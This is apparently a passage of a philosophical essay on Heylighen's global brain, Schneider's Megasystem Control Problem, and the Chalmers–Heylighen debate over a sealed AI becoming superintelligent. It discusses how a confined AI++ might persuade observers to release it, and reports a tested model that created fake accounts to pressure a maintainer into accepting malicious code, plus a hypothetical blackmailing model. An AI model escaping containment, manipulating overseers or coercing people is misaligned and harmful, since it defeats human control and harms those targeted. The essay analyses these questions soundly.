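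Virtue reliabilists can also require more than success for knowledge. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard has suggested that a true belief is knowledge only if it is due to the knower's own abilities and the knower takes responsibility for it. In another chapter of the collection, K. Brad Wray doubts that the members of scientific research teams meet both conditions. In the later *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge* (2022), Pritchard distinguishes people who get help from others in finding something out, people whose own thinking happens partly through others, and groups that are knowers themselves. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who believes in groups of the last kind.

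One argument against group knowledge comes from how people assign blame. Sprevak (2022) explains in *Commentary on ‘Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge’* that blame for malpractice in a scientific team nearly always falls on one researcher, which suggests that credit for the team's discoveries also belongs to individuals. Another commentary with the same title replies that many results of very large teams, such as those in high-energy physics, are probably the work of the group. The argument from blame is weaker for companies than for laboratories, because courts regularly fine the company itself.

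*Mind outside Brain* has received almost no published response. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes it in four sentences, classes it as a form of panpsychism, and offers no criticism.

### What does a coffee room want?

Heylighen and Beigi extend the argument from knowledge to desire. A central coffee room attracts employees, so Ann and Barbara may run into each other there and discover that Barbara's phone isn't working. Heylighen and Beigi say the room embodies the organisation's implicit "desire" that its employees should meet, and they call this a distributed desire. They hope that planners can create a distributed desire for a whole city by designing surroundings that nudge people towards sustainable habits.

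Buildings influence what people do, and a firm may put the coffee room in the middle for that reason. The desire then belonged to whoever planned the building. A coffee room put there only because of the water pipes attracts just as many people, even if the managers would rather they stayed at their desks.

The chapter also defines an organisation's collective desire as the attractor that its course of action moves towards. But a badly run firm may move steadily towards bankruptcy without wanting to go bankrupt. An organisation's goals are easier to identify from what it corrects. A firm that cuts its costs whenever it starts losing money is trying to survive, whether or not it succeeds.

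### From the firm to the global brain

If a chain can run through an outside consultant, it can also run through anyone with an internet connection. Heylighen's 2012 reply to Chalmers describes a global brain that works this way. Search engines find what a user needs by using the choices, and so the judgements, of millions of people. The global brain also has a body of sensors and people who can observe the world and act in it. Its intelligence is "distributed over all its components", unlike that of a stand-alone AI.

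The idea is much older than the internet. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen traces it through writers such as Herbert Spencer, H. G. Wells and the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. He holds that no person, organisation or machine controls the network.

No one controls the network, so it has to improve by itself. In his 2015 talk *The Global Brain*, Heylighen describes a model in which challenges travel between people and devices along links of different strengths. A link gets stronger whenever the agents benefit from a challenge sent along it. If Ann's questions to Barbara keep proving useful, that route becomes the usual one. Heylighen expects this process to bring more coordination and less conflict. He calls the scenario "fundamentally optimistic" and offers it to balance gloomy predictions, including those about superintelligent robots.

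In an earlier paper, *Return to Eden*, Heylighen (2013) went further, predicting that within a few decades the global brain will have practical versions of four divine attributes. It would know everything needed to solve humanity's problems, be available anywhere at any time, supply any product or service at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. He compares the result to the Garden of Eden. He also lists dangers along the way, including failures that cascade through a highly connected network, "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, the loss of human abilities through passive living, and a backlash against rapid change. He proposes precautions such as a "global immune system".

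The model gives little support to the fourth attribute. In it, links grow stronger when they benefit the agents using them, whatever the effect on everyone else. A false story that pleases its readers and earns money for its publisher strengthens the link between them. A psychological parasite can spread this way, through the same process that is supposed to make the network wise. Such a network could become very good at giving people what they respond to without aiming at anyone's happiness.

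Heylighen and Beigi have remained hopeful. At a 2024 conference on the "noosphere", Teilhard's name for a thinking layer around the Earth, Heylighen, Stock and Beigi presented this layer as a key to solving humanity's problems together (*Evolution and Future of the Noosphere*, 2024).

### Schneider's warning

Teilhard's planetary brain had human brains as its neurons. The writer Robert Wright now argues that its neurons will increasingly include AIs, according to Undark's 2026 review of his book *The God Test*. The philosopher Susan Schneider expects a similar network but is much more worried about it. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2026), she calls the older view, including Heylighen's, utopian.

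Schneider's Global Brain Argument has three main premises. The first is that AI becomes "hyperintelligent", which for Schneider includes systems that far outdo people at some things while failing at others. The second is that one or more such systems then become global brains, worldwide networks that adapt to their surroundings and include or cooperate with the leading apps and search engines. The third is that people become "dynamical nodes" that send information to the network and receive feedback from it. Schneider concludes that if all this happens, the connected people become part of a global brain.

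Schneider thinks that AI is already hyperintelligent in her sense and that people are already dynamical nodes. Social media companies, for example, collect data about their users and use it to choose what to show them next. She isn't sure whether a global brain exists yet, but expects one within five to ten years. Her argument doesn't require the network to be conscious or a user's mind to extend into it, and she doubts that using a laptop is enough to extend a mind in this way. Similarly, John contributes to what the firm can do without its expertise becoming part of his own mind.

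Heylighen and Schneider disagree most about what happens when nobody is in charge. In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), Heylighen acknowledges the worry that such a network might be totalitarian but argues it would bring more freedom and diversity. Schneider points out that parts often lose freedom when they join a larger whole, as cells did when they formed multicellular organisms. She also sees power becoming concentrated. She puts Google's share of search engine activity at about 92 per cent, and says a government could use a global brain to watch its whole population.

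Schneider is just as worried about a network that no company or government controls. Rival developers build and test their AI systems separately, but the systems interact on the internet, where together they may behave in ways nobody predicted. Schneider calls this the Megasystem Control Problem. She compares checking one chatbot at a time to studying a single bird to explain how a flock moves.

This is a good reason to test AI systems together, but it doesn't show that they will escape control. Schneider's main example of systems interacting is an OpenAI game of hide-and-seek in which two teams of AI agents stockpiled objects to gain an advantage. Stockpiling was a good way to win, so the example shows that agents find unexpected strategies, but it doesn't show that they would resist being stopped.

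Schneider makes a stronger point about knowledge. Even experts may be unable to say where a network begins and ends, because several networks can share the same app and some of their members may be secret. John can ask Ann whom she consulted, but someone who gets an answer from a global brain may be unable to find out where it came from, and so unable to judge whether the process behind it is reliable. On a virtue reliabilist view, a reliable network might still know the answer, but its users would have no good way to distinguish it from an unreliable network.

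## Why does Heylighen think a "brain in a vat" cannot become superintelligent, and has he been right?

Heylighen proposed the global brain as an alternative to the more familiar idea that superintelligence will grow inside a single machine. Chalmers had defended that idea in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that people will build human-level AI within centuries unless something such as a war prevents it. He also argued that human-level AI will lead to AI+, which is above the human level, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, which is as far above the cleverest people as they are above mice.

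The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, fifty generations multiply intelligence by about 117. If the first gain is 10 per cent but each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers thought such diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious of the obstacles to do with intelligence itself. He doubted they would occur because small differences in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to make a large difference to what people can design.

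### A machine sealed in its own world

Chalmers also worried that an AI with a body could compete with people for space and energy, or attack them. He suggested developing early AI inside a simulated world, where it could act freely but not directly affect ours. In principle, AI systems could keep designing better ones there until they reached AI++, while people watched from outside.

David Chalmers called the perfect confinement of an AI a "leakproof singularity" and concluded that it was unattainable. People have to observe the AI for it to be useful, and whatever they observe affects them. An AI++ that had read human texts could work out how to persuade its observers to release it. To have any hope of containing it, they would have to keep information about themselves from reaching it.

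Heylighen's 2012 reply, *A brain in a vat cannot break out*, is named after the thought experiment in which a computer feeds signals to a brain in a tank. He thinks a machine in the brain's position would never become clever enough to escape.

One of Heylighen's arguments is that intelligence is continuous feedback between an agent and its environment. Someone crossing a busy road keeps looking and adjusting rather than calculating the whole route in advance. A related argument is that knowledge comes from acting in the world and seeing what happens. A chemist can't tell just by thinking whether a new compound is poisonous, and a sealed machine would have the same problem with everything outside its memory.

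Heylighen also argues that an intelligent agent needs values to pick out which facts and options matter, because there are always too many to consider. He thinks programmers can't simply install human values, since people are unaware of most of their own, and a machine can't develop values in isolation, because nothing that happens there is good or bad for it.

These arguments are strong against a machine with no input at all. But Chalmers's AI has a simulated world to act in, and that world can give it feedback. If the world contains food and predators or their equivalents, some events will be good for the AI and others bad. The AI can't get feedback from *our* world, so the arguments give more reason to expect it to be ignorant of our world than to lack intelligence.

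### Square roots and supercompilers

Finally, Heylighen argues that self-improvement in a closed system levels off. He illustrates this with a calculator. If you enter 100 and keep pressing the square-root key, the display shows 10, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33 and so on, with each change smaller than the last as the number approaches 1.

The example shows that a process can level off when it works on its own output, but not that it must. If you enter 10 and keep pressing the squaring key, the display shows 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Both keys raise a number to some power a. After n presses, the number's logarithm is aⁿ times its starting value, so it shrinks towards zero if a is less than 1 and grows without limit if a is more than 1. We can only find out which key self-improving AI resembles by studying AI.

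His other example is a supercompiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. Applied repeatedly to its own code, it might become 2 times faster, then another 1.3 times, then another 1.1 times, or 2.86 times in all. These figures are also only illustrative, but the example supports a stronger argument. A program that speeds up other programs without changing what they do will also speed itself up without changing what it does, so it gains no new methods. An intelligence explosion needs designers that find better methods, and Heylighen thinks a closed system soon runs out of them.

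### Chalmers's answer

The journal that published the 2010 article printed 26 responses to it. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers counted Heylighen among seven wholehearted sceptics and complained that Heylighen had not really engaged with the argument. The label "sceptic" is right only if a singularity has to come from machines that design better machines. Heylighen expects a singularity, but one that spreads across a network of people and technology.

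Chalmers answers that if intelligence requires a body and a culture, engineers can supply them. They can put the AI in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain's physical and cultural surroundings along with the brain. He admits that this would take more computing power, and casually allows an extra century for it. Heylighen's only reason for thinking that an AI would lack values is that values need a rich environment, so the worry does not apply to an AI that has one.

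This is a good answer to the claim that AI cannot become intelligent. It also shows that Chalmers's argument depended little on the sealed machine. He had proposed the virtual world as a precaution, and had already written that an intelligence explosion inside it "may be limited" by the speed of the computer running it. If the early systems proved benign, people could let them out in stages and eventually connect them to bodies in our world.

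The answer is less convincing about speed. An AI can't learn how a drug affects the liver from a simulation that leaves that effect out, and a simulation detailed enough to include it might cost more than a clinical trial. Heylighen's argument therefore still holds in a weaker form, which is that if each generation of AI has to wait for real-world experiments before it can design the next, the explosion will be slower than calculations based on thinking speed suggest.

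Neither Heylighen nor Chalmers settled whether self-improvement levels off. Another critic, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, also raised this objection, pointing out that a series of ever smaller gains can reach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined the generations so that each exceeds the last by at least a fixed amount. This definition excludes McDermott's series, but Chalmers accepted that one can still doubt whether there will always be a next generation. He was disappointed that none of the 26 responses focused on the proportionality thesis, which he thought might decide the whole question.

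### What the 2018 chapter adds

The 2012 reply and *Mind outside Brain* both reject Cartesian materialism, the view that the mind is confined to the skull. In both, Heylighen describes thinking as a process rather than a thing. Chalmers is an odd target for this criticism, because he co-wrote *The Extended Mind* and so already accepts that a notebook can be part of someone's thinking. He can also consistently accept AI in a virtual world, because he cares about the role the notebook plays, and a simulated notebook could play that role for someone in a simulated world.

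The chapter's panpsychism doesn't support the objection to a disembodied superintelligence, because if all active matter has a trace of mind, so does an isolated computer. Heylighen and Beigi also attribute memory and deliberation to networks whose response depends on their internal state, and a simulated world could contain any number of such networks. Even the firm that handled the Norwegian pump order could run inside one computer, with a program in place of each employee.

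Heylighen needs the further claim that intelligence depends on open interaction with the real world to rule out a superintelligent brain in a vat. The 2012 reply depends on that claim, and its argument would be just as strong if particles had no minds.

### Bodiless machines that learned from people

In 2012 Heylighen expected little progress from stand-alone AI and thought that human-like intelligence needs something like a human body. Both expectations now look wrong. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no bodies and acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict text. Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes their answers as virtually indistinguishable from those of an intelligent person with very deep and broad expertise.

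They can do more than answer questions. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that mathematicians had been trying to solve since 1991. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

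But an LLM differs from a brain in a vat because it learns from billions of documents by people who have acted in the world, and it can use search engines and other tools. Developers also run large teams of AI agents that divide up a task, as a firm's employees do. All this fits Heylighen's view that knowledge comes from agents who act. But he underestimated how much of that knowledge a system that has never acted can gain from text alone. Chalmers came closer to anticipating this in 2010, when he worried about what an AI might learn about us by reading.

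Because these systems are open, their success doesn't refute the claim about closed ones. Game-playing programs are a better test. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, played against itself, and within a day was beating the strongest chess program of the time. A closed system had improved itself far beyond the human level. Chess is an easy case, though, because the rules alone determine which positions win.

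Mathematics is similar in that a computer can check a proof without observing the outside world. A system can therefore improve a great deal without outside input in fields where it can check its own work. Heylighen's argument is much stronger in medicine, where nobody can tell whether a treatment works without trying it on patients.

### What Heylighen thinks now

Heylighen has fitted LLMs into his theory by treating them as part of the global brain. In a 2024 episode of a podcast about science and religion, *Why AI Optimism and Our Values can Synergize with Francis Heylighen*, he called "artificial intelligence" a misnomer because these systems really have "collective intelligence", which they absorbed from millions of human authors. He was not afraid that they would become independent, because he expected people to keep feeding them information. An AI, he said, "can only repeat what it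 has learned from what people have put in".

New proofs of open conjectures are hard to describe as repetition. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Heylighen acknowledges AI's impressive results in mathematics but says they belong to a "closed-world domain". He cites early evidence from two case studies that AI agents still do much worse than people at open-ended research. He also repeats his 2012 claim that a system cannot learn much about the world beyond the data it already has by working on itself, however much it does so. He accepts that AI can make its own software more efficient, and compares the benefit to that of faster processors.

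The distinction between closed and open problems is reasonable, but Heylighen concedes a good deal by drawing it. The 2012 reply was about whether an isolated system could become superintelligent at all, and he now accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance in mathematics, programming and chess. Programming is the skill an AI would need most to improve itself.

He has changed his mind more about values. In 2012 he thought that nobody could install them in an AI. He now says that LLMs pick them up from human writing along with everything else, because people mostly recommend what their readers will find acceptable. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly produce a word such as "wrong". He distinguishes these "acquired preferences" from the inherent values of living things, which evolved because organisms have to keep themselves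 alive. An animal that spits out a bitter berry, for example, is avoiding poison that might kill it. An LLM doesn't have to keep itself alive, and Heylighen infers that it has no drive to survive or to dominate people.

He extends this into an argument against the fear that a superintelligent AI might pursue some trivial goal, such as making paperclips, at everyone's expense. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns. That gives 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess, so an intelligent system needs some sense of what is relevant. LLMs get theirs from texts that are full of human values. Heylighen concludes that an LLM asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using people as raw material, and that a machine with only one goal would be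 unable to tell which possibilities were relevant.

AlphaZero is a counterexample to the last step. It has a single goal, winning, and it copes with all those sequences because it has learned which moves are worth examining. Heylighen could reply that this works only in a small world like chess, but then the problem is the size of the world, not the single goal. He also admits that users can get around the guardrails that stop a model from helping with a bomb or a break-in. When they do, the model still has its knowledge but its values no longer constrain its answers, so knowledge and values are easier to separate than he suggests.

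In 2012, Heylighen called the fear of machines turning against people a "paranoid fantasy", but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that a model under test created fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Such behaviour need not involve any wish for power. The 2026 paper allows for something similar, a model that blackmails its user's boss to save the user's job, and Heylighen expects better guardrails to prevent such cases. But a machine's lack of drives of its own does not reduce the harm to the person it targets.

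Heylighen still thinks a machine without a living body lacks feeling. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) similarly argue in *From Maps to Metabolism* that sensors and motors would not make a robot conscious and that consciousness depends on something like a metabolism. In March 2026 Heylighen published the essays "Why LLMs are Not Sentient" and "Can Chatbots suffer?" in his newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*. In the August paper he cites the second essay to argue that an "upset" chatbot has not changed inside, and that deleting the record of the conversation would remove every trace of the upset.

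That is a strange argument from someone who believes in minds outside brains. Like Otto's notebook, the chatbot's record carries earlier events forward and affects what happens next. If someone destroyed the notebook, Otto would lose the museum's address, but it wouldn't follow that he had never known it. Heylighen's better reason for doubting that chatbots suffer is that nothing in a conversation can help or harm them.

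Heylighen does see one way AI could become dangerous in its own right. If agents could copy themselves with variations, the versions that spread best would multiply, whether or not they were useful to people, and might compete with us for electricity. Such agents would be out in the world with something to gain or lose, so they could develop the values that he thought a brain in a vat could never have.
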